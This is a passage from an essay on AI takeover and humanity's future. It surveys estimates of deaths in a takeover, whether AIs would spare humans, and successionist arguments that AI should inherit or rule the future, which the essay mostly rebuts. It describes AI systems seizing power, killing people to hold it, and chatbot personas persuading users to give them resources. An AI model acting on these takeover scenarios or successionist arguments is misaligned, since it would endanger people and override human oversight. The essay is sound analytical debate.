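An AI could also have selfish reasons to spare humans. If it expected to meet other powerful civilisations, it might want a record of treating weaker parties decently, or it might keep humans in case another civilisation wanted to buy them. Some writers also suggest "acausal trade", a kind of cooperation between parties who never communicate but can predict what the other would do. Soares thinks the versions he has looked at are confused. He does accept that an AI might sell stored human minds to aliens, though few people would consider that a rescue.

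Ryan Greenblatt tries to put numbers on all this in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He describes them as speculative, low-effort notes. Assuming that AI systems seize power against their developers' intentions, he expects about half of the people then alive to die, and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. His estimate for extinction has three parts:

- About 15% comes from industry that destroys the human habitat. He thinks it 85% likely that AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and 80% likely that a small motive would be enough. Multiplied together, these give about 70%, and he then allows for some AI systems caring a good deal more.
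- About 5% comes from the takeover itself, since killing people might help an AI to win power or hold on to it.
- About 4% comes from AI systems that actively want to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them.

A small motive would help mainly with the first danger. Even there, it might fail if the AI cared a lot about a month's delay, or if several AI systems were racing each other and none could slow down without falling behind. An AI might also never act on the motive. Greenblatt observes that human organisations are bad at carrying out very minor priorities that need very few resources. Christiano largely agrees about the dangers, and puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%. He thinks war between AI systems is the most likely cause.

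The way to keep humans alive that uses the fewest resources might not be one they would choose. Greenblatt thinks preserving the Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. The AI could use less by moving people into shelters while the oceans boiled. Keeping people only as uploads might take as little as a trillionth. These small fractions are therefore a better argument that humans would survive in some form than that life on Earth would continue as they know it.

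Yudkowsky and Soares object that slight concern of the right kind is hard to produce. They write in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI would have to care about people "in precisely the right way". If it wanted something that resembled human happiness, beings designed for the purpose would satisfy that want better than humans would. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation, as people restoring a wilderness might be tempted to leave out the parasites.

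A reader of Greenblatt's notes made the problem more precise. Suppose an AI values each star it can use at 1,000 points, values each star that humans use at 10, and loses one point for every living person it kills. It would lose eight billion points by killing eight billion people, so it would give up to eight million stars to avoid doing so. But it would never give humans even one star simply for them to use, because it would lose 1,000 points and gain only 10. It might also let humanity die out peacefully, because it objects to killing living people but puts no value on their having children.

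The same reader thinks there is at most a 10% to 15% chance that an AI would care even this much, partly because developers who could instil the right kind of concern would probably also have prevented the takeover. Greenblatt puts the chance at 85%. Neither estimate is based on measurement, and human behaviour doesn't show which is closer, since people protect pandas but have wiped out many other species without noticing.

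Critics of Yudkowsky's comparison point out that Arnault gives large sums to charity and would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species. One answer is that humans might not be the only ones asking. If every earlier generation of AI systems also wanted a planet, and a billion claims were as good as ours, honouring them all would take about 45% of the Sun's output. Humans could reply that they are only asking to keep what they already have, but that would persuade only an AI that cares who had it first.

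### A small share, for ever

Humans might survive comfortably, but with no say over most of the universe, if slight concern from AI systems were enough to protect them. The forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that this is a likely outcome if companies build AGI soon. It assumes only that AI systems would care about humanity roughly as much as people might care about an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most of us wouldn't want to exterminate the octopuses if they were harmless and keeping them alive took almost no resources.

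On this view, humans would probably live well. Factory farmers mistreat pigs to profit from their meat, and conquerors exploited people for their labour. A mature superintelligence would have no use for human bodies or work, so it would have no comparable reason to make people suffer. It would also be skilled enough to easily provide the best medicine and housing possible with the matter and energy it allotted to humans.

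Even a very small share of the reachable universe could be enormous. The post estimates that about four billion galaxies are within reach. If each has a hundred billion stars, a trillionth of the total is 400 million stars, or one for every twenty people alive today. But the figures for how much an AI would give up by sparing humans don't measure how much humans would receive. In the reader's example, the AI would give up millions of stars, but humans would be left with only one planet.

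The loss would become clearer over time. People who wanted to enhance their minds to match the ruling AI systems would run out of matter to do it with. After trillions of years, energy would become scarce everywhere, and a civilisation with a small share would have to shrink or die out sooner. These limits hardly matter to someone who mainly wants a long and happy life on Earth, but they are a disaster for someone who hopes that humanity will fill the galaxies.

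The post also assumes that a superintelligence would govern the world even if developers fully aligned it with human interests. Anyone who accepts this already accepts something very close to the availability premise. The argument that humans could live well on a small share doesn't need this assumption.

One reader thought the balance was fragile, since an AI that valued humans slightly less would let them die and one that valued them slightly more would share power. Another worried that in the early years, AI systems would be building at top speed and might not want to wait for people to get out of the way. In reply, the author suggested that a superintelligence willing to devote very few resources to humans could recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, without even uploading anyone. Everyone alive at the time would die, though humanity would technically have a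 future. A promise that "humans" will survive therefore needs to specify whether it means the people alive at the time, their children or the species.

### A ruler that wants what people want

An AI might care about humans a great deal and rule for their benefit. Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that such an AI should aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would agree on if they knew more, thought more clearly and had grown up closer together. There is an argument that even this kind of rule would conflict with what people want:

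1. People generally try to gain control over their surroundings, their health and their own lives.
2. Humanity's considered wishes therefore include control over its own future.
3. A superintelligence would also seek control, since control helps with almost any goal.
4. So AI rule would be good for humans only if the AI always put their considered wishes ahead of its own power, and nobody knows how to build such an AI.

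If the second step is right, an AI that took those wishes seriously would return final authority to humans, or never take it. Benevolent AI rule would then be at most a temporary stage on the way to human-led civilisation.

But the second step is doubtful. Airline passengers want to arrive safely and don't want to fly the plane. A woman may insist on choosing her own job and religion without caring whether humans or machines decide who settles Mars. Scott Alexander would rather let a fully aligned AI choose its own direction. Nobody knows what everyone would want after much more thought, so it is premature to assume they would insist on ruling. But unlike airline passengers, who can choose another airline, people living under a superintelligence might have nowhere else to go.

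### Kept, protected or self-governing

Faggella's series of interviews about worthy successors opened in July 2024 with The Trajectory's *Nick Bostrom* (2024), subtitled "AGI That Saves Room for Us". Bostrom does not think humans should have all the room, and his draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) warns that an exclusive focus on the welfare of humans and other life on Earth "may be objectionable and unwise". Room for humans could mean at least three arrangements.

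| | Kept | Protected | Governing their own territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs daily life? | AI systems | Humans | Humans |
| Who deals with outside threats? | AI systems | AI systems | Humans, with AI systems that answer to them |
| What can humans do if the ruling AI changes its mind? | Nothing | Almost nothing | Perhaps make it pay a price |
| What do humans have? | Survival and perhaps welfare | Survival, probably welfare, and self-government on sufferance | The same, with more security |

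People kept by an AI would live much as pets do, and perhaps as happily. The AI might choose their homes, their partners and how many children they have, as Tegmark's zookeeper might. A small population would be enough if the AI only wanted the species to exist. Some commenters on Yudkowsky's essay thought being a happy pet was obviously better than being dead. Others used "pet" more broadly, for anyone whose choices no longer affect where civilisation goes, however free their private lives are. By that definition, the people of the protected Earth described at the start would be pets too, which seems wrong because they elect a parliament.

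*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that people could still govern themselves under a superintelligence. Everything you do obeys the laws of physics, but physics doesn't force you to marry one person instead of another. In the same way, a superintelligence could set limits on a society and leave the decisions within them to its members. The comparison is imperfect because a superintelligence, unlike physics, could have preferences about whom you marry and change the limits if it disliked your choice.

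Does self-government count if another power can take it away? The British Parliament has the legal power to abolish the Scottish Parliament, yet few people would deny that Scots run their own schools and hospitals. Philosophers in the republican tradition have a stricter idea of freedom, in which a slave with a kind master is still unfree because he depends on the master's goodwill. Scots can rely on much more than goodwill. They have votes, courts and money, and many people in England would object if the Scottish Parliament were abolished, so abolishing it would have serious consequences for the British Parliament.

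American Indian nations have had less protection. In 1831 the US Supreme Court said the Cherokee's relation to the United States resembled that of "a ward to his guardian". Seven years later the army forced them off their land, and thousands died. In the 1950s and 1960s Congress ended its recognition of more than a hundred tribes, though it later restored many of them. Today the Cherokee Nation elects its own government and runs its own courts and police, but Congress can still limit its self-government.

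Property rights might not protect a human territory for long either. One of Yudkowsky's readers asked how people could respect the property rights of dogs, since anyone who traded with a dog could cheat it of everything. Humans might do almost as badly in bargains with a superintelligence. From 1887 the US government divided much of Native American tribes' land into private plots and sold the land it called surplus. Many of the new owners sold or lost their plots, and by 1934 tribal land had shrunk from about 138 million acres to 48 million. A ban on selling human territory to AI systems would prevent this, but someone would have to enforce it. If the ruling AI enforced it, humans would be a little closer to being its wards.

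Revocable self-government is worth having, and it counts as the third grade of human-centred future for as long as it lasts. The important questions are how likely the ruling AI is to revoke it and how much the AI would lose by doing so. Humans who still had loyal AI systems, or who lived among several AI powers that kept each other in check, might be able to increase that loss. Humans with no such help would depend entirely on the ruling AI's goals. Those goals might stay the same for a very long time, but people might have no way to check what they were.

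That is another reason to settle terms early, while people still control the computers and power stations and can insist on a territory, a share of resources and AI guardians whose goals they have tested.

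## Should humans want to stay at the centre?

Some people, called successionists, think that humans should eventually give way to a better kind of being, and would turn down human leadership even if they were sure it was possible. The milder view is that AI systems should make the important decisions, because they would decide more wisely, while people live on under their rule. Those who hold the stronger view would accept, or even welcome, a universe in which humans had died out and only machines had experiences.

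### The case for a successor

Successionists give various reasons, but many rely on an argument like this:

1. A being matters morally because of traits such as consciousness, not because of its species.
2. AI systems or posthumans could have much more of these traits than humans do.
3. A future led by such beings could therefore be better than one led by humans.
4. So humans should be willing to give way to them.

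In his essay *A Worthy Successor*, Faggella describes a posthuman intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that you would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. It would need to have consciousness, ideally far richer than ours, and what he calls autopoiesis, roughly the ability to keep itself going and develop new powers and new kinds of experience. A machine that lacked either trait would fail his test, however brilliant or blissful it was. The Trajectory's *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games* describes Faggella's interview series as a search for intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity".

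At the symposium where Brad Carson defended AI as a tool, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it for now. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further, we should let it. Vox reports that the audience applauded loudly and that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended.

In a passage quoted in Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Richard Sutton compares AI to children, whom parents guide and teach but who "grow into their own beings". According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Sutton accepts that AI might "displace us from existence" and thinks people should not resist. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier called such machines our "mind children".

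In *On the Future* (2018), the astronomer Martin Rees wrote that we should welcome a future belonging to intelligent machines if they were conscious, but that it would seem bleak if they had no inner life. He expected such machines to flourish mainly in deep space, so his view doesn't require anyone on Earth to die.

### Does it matter that we are human?

The philosopher Peter Singer is the best-known defender of the first step. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), he argued that similar interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. If a pig and a child feel the same amount of pain, the pig's pain matters just as much. He called bias towards one's own species "speciesism" and compared it to racism. Some AI enthusiasts have borrowed the word. According to Sigal Samuel's Vox article, Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism in 2015 because Musk didn't want digital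 minds to take over.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended a preference for humans in his posthumous essay "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He agreed that humans have no special importance to the universe, but argued that nothing else does either, so favouring humans doesn't overrate their cosmic importance. Someone who rescues a person before a dog only has to think that humans matter more to us. Williams also thought racism was a poor comparison, because people openly give "it's a human being" as a reason, whereas racists usually feel they must back up "he's white" with false claims about character or intelligence.

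Williams then imagined wise, fair-minded aliens who study human history and conclude that this part of the universe would be better off without us. Some people might feel obliged to help the aliens. Williams thought the only question left to ask such people was which side they were on.

Singer replied that people ask the same question in wars to make anyone with doubts look like a traitor. His warning is fair, because people have used group loyalty to excuse terrible things. But loyalty can have limits. A mother may save her own child from a fire before a stranger's, even if she doesn't think her child is more valuable, but she may not kill the stranger's child to get a kidney. Similarly, partiality can justify people in keeping their lives and institutions, but not in torturing conscious machines. The argument from partiality is also weaker when applied to AIs than to pigs, because an AI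 could answer Williams by saying that it was on its own side.

Rejecting speciesism doesn't commit anyone to successionism either. Singer has discussed worthy successors with Faggella in The Trajectory's *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good*, but his principle supports successionism less than its advocates might expect. It counts human interests equally with everyone else's, and billions of people have a strong interest in staying alive. An AI that killed them for the sake of its own kind would be speciesist in the same way as a farmer who kills animals for people to eat.

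### More of what?

The second step requires a way to compare the value of different minds. Some technologists suggest complexity, since brains and societies are complex, but by one standard mathematical measure nothing is more complex than random noise. Others suggest entropy, but that is highest when everything has spread out into a thin gas. Faggella proposes "potentia", his term for the whole range of powers that living things use to survive and grow. This avoids ranking noise or gas highest, but nobody knows how to measure potentia.

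In a 2026 online debate about successionism, one critic imagined a man who wants to replace a forest with plastic plants. Whatever you say you like about the forest, he promises that his plants will have more of it. You can't list everything you value about real trees, so you can't prove him wrong, but you would probably lose something precious if you let him go ahead.

A defender of some kinds of succession replied that plastic was an unfair example. Loggers and an imported fungus have already spoiled many American forests, and few walkers would object to a forest with bigger trees, more species and no ticks. People can recognise an improvement without a formula for value. But the defender wouldn't want to replace every forest, because variety is valuable too. Applied to humanity, this view gives people reason to create new kinds of mind while keeping human minds.

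It is hard to judge whether an AI is conscious. The philosopher Henry Shevlin predicts that the public will attribute consciousness to AI long before scientists can tell whether it is right. He thinks the science is too chaotic for experts to reach a consensus that could counter the public's view, according to the listing for the Conspicuous Cognition Podcast. What an AI says about itself may not help much. Kulveit observes that some characters adopted by ChatGPT 4o, an older model, persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. A more capable system would presumably be more persuasive, whether or not it felt anything.

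| | If the machines are conscious | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the final say | The machines may suffer, but people can change how they treat them | People have useful tools |
| Humans die out and machines inherit everything | The future may be good or bad for the machines | Nobody is left to enjoy anything |

People could make a terrible mistake by treating conscious machines as tools, but they could still discover the mistake and stop. If they gave the universe to machines that felt nothing, nobody would ever find out. Rees's condition is therefore a good reason to delay any decision to step aside, since no one yet knows how to tell whether a machine meets it.

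Even proof that machines had richer experiences than ours might not give them a stronger claim to the future. Few people think that someone with intense feelings has a right to take the house of someone with milder ones. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gets so much happiness from everything that maximising total happiness would require everyone else to give it all they had. Most people who hear about the monster start to doubt that total happiness is all that matters. But a strict utilitarian might accept the sacrifice, so richer experiences can't establish a stronger claim without a theory of how to weigh one being's good against another's.

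### Valuing AI minds without replacing humans

Even someone who wants the future to contain as much value as possible has little to gain from removing humans. Suppose that four billion galaxies are within reach, as in the earlier estimate, and that AI civilisations would create 1,000 times as much value in each galaxy as humans would. Leaving one galaxy to humans would reduce the total by about one part in four billion. Bostrom notes that human values are "resource-satiable", meaning that most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. Letting humans live well would therefore reduce the total value very little.

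But this arithmetic is only a reason to keep humans alive and well, not to give them the final say over the other galaxies. A successionist could accept it and still want AI to govern, arguing that AI rulers would be wiser and harder to bribe. People already let judges and central bankers make decisions that most voters don't understand, but voters can still elect a parliament that changes the laws that judges apply. They could similarly get most of the benefit of superintelligent advice while keeping the right to refuse it. Joe Carlsmith described roughly this kind of civilisation to Faggella, a wiser one in which AI would help people think more clearly instead of replacing them.

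The best objection to human rule is that humans might mistreat AI. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, which is a reason to doubt that they would treat conscious software well. One participant in the online debate asked what would happen if keeping humans in control caused enormous suffering among AI systems. Shevlin raises the related question of whether developers wrong a mind by designing it to sincerely love serving. He calls this "the house elf problem", after the magical servants in the Harry Potter books.

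A human-led civilisation that relied on deferential AI would have to face this problem. It might avoid building systems that were likely to be conscious, or it might build them but give them legal protection and let them refuse some work. It could give them votes, though human voters would then lose some of their final say. Somebody who cares a great deal about AI minds might prefer shared government for that reason, but none of these remedies requires humans to disappear.

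### The people who would be replaced

Sutton's comparison of AI to children leaves out consent. Most parents choose to have children, who take over as their parents grow old and don't displace them while they are healthy. But a few companies are building advanced AI, and most of humanity has never agreed to give way to it. Kulveit argues that because most people want their own children to inherit the future, successionists would have to use force or trickery to achieve their goal.

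Some plans for succession would leave out most people even if everyone agreed to them. A biologist at the New York symposium told Samuel that humans should merge with AI, but that only a select group would make it through. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* predicts that billionaires would keep such a merger to themselves. This prediction is speculative, but anyone who calls merger humanity's future should explain how a farmer in Malawi would take part.

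A successionist might answer that majorities are often wrong, as they were about slavery. But that example counts against successionism, because slavery made people suffer without their consent. A principle against doing that would protect humans from AI, and it would also protect conscious AI from humans.

Requiring consent doesn't rule out every kind of succession. One defender of succession imagined a woman fifty years from now who knows an AI that is kind, clever and poetic, and who would rather leave the world to it than have children. If she hasn't been tricked, she doesn't seem to wrong anyone. If everyone freely made the same choice, humanity would end without anyone being killed. Many people would still find this sad, but they would need an objection other than lack of consent.

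Another participant felt no more attached to humans 10,000 years from now than to AI of the same period, since neither would share his values. This attitude to the distant future is consistent, but it doesn't address people alive today who expect to live to see superintelligence.

### The successor people would actually get

Successionists usually describe a very good successor, but companies would build the real one under pressure from rivals. Kulveit accuses successionists of moving between two claims. The first, that some form of succession might one day be desirable, is easy to defend. The second, that the successor likely to arrive by default would be good, needs separate evidence.

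Suppose that a lasting human-led future is worth 1, a worthy successor is worth 10, and an unworthy one is worth nothing. If developers hurry and have a 5% chance of building a worthy successor, the expected value is only 0.5, half that of staying human-led. If another century of research raised the chance to 50%, the expected value would be 5. Even if a century's delay carried a 30% risk that nobody ever built a successor, leaving humans in charge, the expected value would be 3.8:

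(0.7 × 5) + (0.3 × 1) = 3.8

The numbers are invented, but if the real ones are at all similar, a successionist should be among the most careful people in the field. Faggella partly agrees, since he doesn't expect the first strong AI to be a worthy successor. Kulveit adds that humans, individually and together, could become much wiser than they are. He thinks they should do that first, and could then decide whether to hand over to AI.

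Bostrom accepts that a delay of a century is negligible on an astronomical timescale, but worries that some delays would never end. He compares two six-month pauses. In one, the leading developer stops voluntarily to check its safety measures, and the pause ends when rivals catch up. In the other, campaigners win a worldwide ban, and the agencies that enforce it grow stronger and extend it. He thinks the second is much more likely to prevent superintelligence permanently. Someone who wants humans to stay in charge might see that as an advantage.

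### The cosmic host

Bostrom's own proposal, in his draft on the "cosmic host", is more cautious than Faggella's. It has four parts:

1. Very powerful beings probably exist somewhere. They might be advanced civilisations in an immense universe, beings who are running our world as a simulation, or gods. Bostrom calls them the cosmic host.
2. These beings may have norms that most of them respect, much as countries have laws of war.
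3. Humans would have reasons to respect these norms too. The host might reward or punish us, and even if it didn't, a polite guest follows the rules of the house. The host may also know more than we do about right and wrong.
4. People should therefore aim to build superintelligence that would be a "good cosmic citizen", one that cooperates with others and doesn't insist on having its makers' way at any cost.

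Bostrom compares caring only about humans to the selfishness of someone who pursues only his own interests. But he allows that a good citizen can spend some of its resources on itself, and that the citizen could be a superintelligent civilisation that humanity develops into. A human-led civilisation could apparently be a good citizen, if it treated other minds well and didn't take everything within reach.

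Bostrom thinks the host might want us to build superintelligence, because a superintelligence would understand cosmic norms and could act on them. He also thinks it might be technically easier to build an AI that needs few resources and gets on with its neighbours than one that fully shares human wishes. The host might be satisfied with the easier kind even if humans weren't.

Bostrom's argument is very hard to act on, because nobody can ask the cosmic host what its rules are. Its members might agree that each planet's natives should stay in charge of their machines, or that young civilisations should not build superintelligence. Bostrom lists several ways the host might count votes, including one per person, one per civilisation and one per unit of energy, and doesn't claim to know which it would use. His argument is a good reason for humility towards minds people may one day meet, but not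 a clear reason to give them control of the Earth.

### Rival kinds of humanism

People who reject successionism disagree about what to put in its place. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical on AI, with Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah seated beside him. Palladium's *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds a deep tension behind this show of unity. The Church believes in the dignity of finite human beings, and the Pope warns against seeking transcendence through earthly means. Many in Silicon Valley also consider themselves humanists, but they admire people for overcoming their limits. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for example, hopes AI will help most people now alive live as long as they want.

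Samuel finds the Pope's answer insufficient because humans have never stayed the same; farming, for example, changed the shape of our jaws. She calls for a new humanism for deciding which changes to welcome and which to refuse. Her reason for not giving way to machines, which is close to Williams's, is that value is "always value to someone", and "we're valuable to us". This is a good answer to anyone who claims to judge humanity from outside. But if machines become conscious, they will be "someone" too, so her principle would have to cover them.

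Dean Ball of OpenAI calls himself an "unapologetic human chauvinist" and bases human primacy on history. He argues that civilisation belongs to humans because they built it from nothing and worked out morality and law. But AI systems have learned from almost the entire written record and might count as heirs too, which Ball accepts in some sense. A researcher from a large AI company drew a very different conclusion, telling Samuel he was content for humans to die out because the human spirit would live on in AI trained on their writing. Ball is more persuasive when he argues that a citizen doesn't lose his standing because his neighbour has better judgement. But this supports equal standing, which a conscious AI might also claim, more than it supports human primacy.

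*Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, the Harvard Salient's review of Ball's October lecture, shares his conclusion but finds his defence thin. It says he gave no account of virtue or of what makes human life good, and relied mostly on restricting AI. This is a reasonable complaint about persuasion. People don't need a theory of the good life to want to go on living, but a society that might have to give up some of AI's benefits will want to know what it would be protecting.

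A critic in the online debate suggested that people should be more territorial, and that they may defend their place in the world without proving that it is optimal. A defender of successionism pointed out that AI companies could defend their plans in the same way, and a superintelligence could claim the whole reachable universe. Territorial feeling needs a rule that applies to both sides, such as respect for what others already have. Under that rule, humans could keep their home and AI systems could claim unused space.

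### From "inevitable" to "acceptable"

Sutton thinks that succession is inevitable and that people shouldn't resist it. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because an inevitable outcome can still be worth delaying, as death is.

If nobody can prevent the outcome, helping it along is as pointless as resisting it, so the futility of resistance does not connect the two claims. Advice against resistance is useful only if resistance could change something, such as the date, the kind of successor or what happens to the people it replaces. The date alone could matter a great deal, since a century's delay would let nearly everyone alive today live out their lives.

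Kulveit quotes Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who think the only real choice about the technological revolution they foresee is whether to hasten it or let others start it. Even if they are right, that wouldn't by itself justify hastening it, just as knowing that somebody will eventually rob a neighbour wouldn't justify robbing him first.

Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the "effective accelerationism" movement, relies on a theory that matter tends to organise itself in ways that capture energy and spread it around. He concludes that people should help this process along. But a physical tendency doesn't by itself give people a reason to further it, just as water's tendency to run downhill doesn't make it wrong to build dams.

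Faggella's hope for a graceful exit is a more sensible way to reason from inevitability. It is like a doctor turning to pain relief when a patient can't be cured. This is the right response to an incurable disease, but giving up on a treatable patient would be a disaster, so anyone who reasons this way needs very good evidence that nothing else will work.

Such confidence can also change. According to The Nation, Sam Altman wrote in 2017 that humans could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or merge with it. He has since said that OpenAI wants to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them". The Nation suggests that he may have said this to reassure the public. Whatever his motive, the later statement describes a third option, in which AI is a tool for people.

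### Does the belief spread because it comforts people?

Kulveit, who also led the work on gradual disempowerment, explains why successionism might spread whether or not it is true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic. They also want to think of themselves as good, dread becoming obsolete, want to be on the winning side of history, and have learned to associate technology with progress. Holding these thoughts together is painful. People who come to believe that AI is humanity's rightful heir can stop worrying, because they can now see the same work as heroic.

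Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among people close to AI development. He doesn't think successionism is the usual way to relieve it, since people can also tell themselves that the risk is low or that it is better if "the good guys" build AI first. His account is plausible, but he supports it with quotations and a general theory of how ideas spread, not with measurements. A survey could test it by checking whether AI workers who are more distressed by their work are more likely to become successionists later.

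Even if Kulveit is right about why successionism appeals to people, that doesn't show it is false. A patient who finds a lump may be quick to believe a doctor who says it is harmless, because she badly wants that to be true. The lump may still be harmless, and a biopsy can show whether it is. Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he sets that question aside for most of his essay and lists his counter-arguments separately.

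His account can weaken one kind of evidence for successionism, which is that well-informed people believe it. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that successionism is right, and then learn that a well-informed AI researcher believes it. If 30% of such researchers would believe it if it were true, and only 5% if it were false, your estimate should rise to 60%. But if successionism is so comforting that 25% would believe it even if it were false, your estimate should rise only to 23%. The researcher's arguments are as good or bad as before, but her acceptance of them is now very weak evidence.

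One reader objected that it was bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that somebody could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety, since they also get to be heroes. Another reader strongly disagreed, arguing that people in the industry who want to replace humanity are dangerous and that it helps to know how they came to that view. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about the spread of beliefs in AI doom.

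Defenders of humanity can hold comfortable beliefs too. Ball warns that many of them insist AI is a mere tool without "genuine understanding", which he considers complacent. Kulveit likewise expects that defences of humanity which deny AI's abilities will fail as those abilities grow. He hopes that people who know how comfortable beliefs spread will pause before accepting one that flatters them. That is good advice both for engineers who think their work serves cosmic evolution and for critics who think they are saving the human race.
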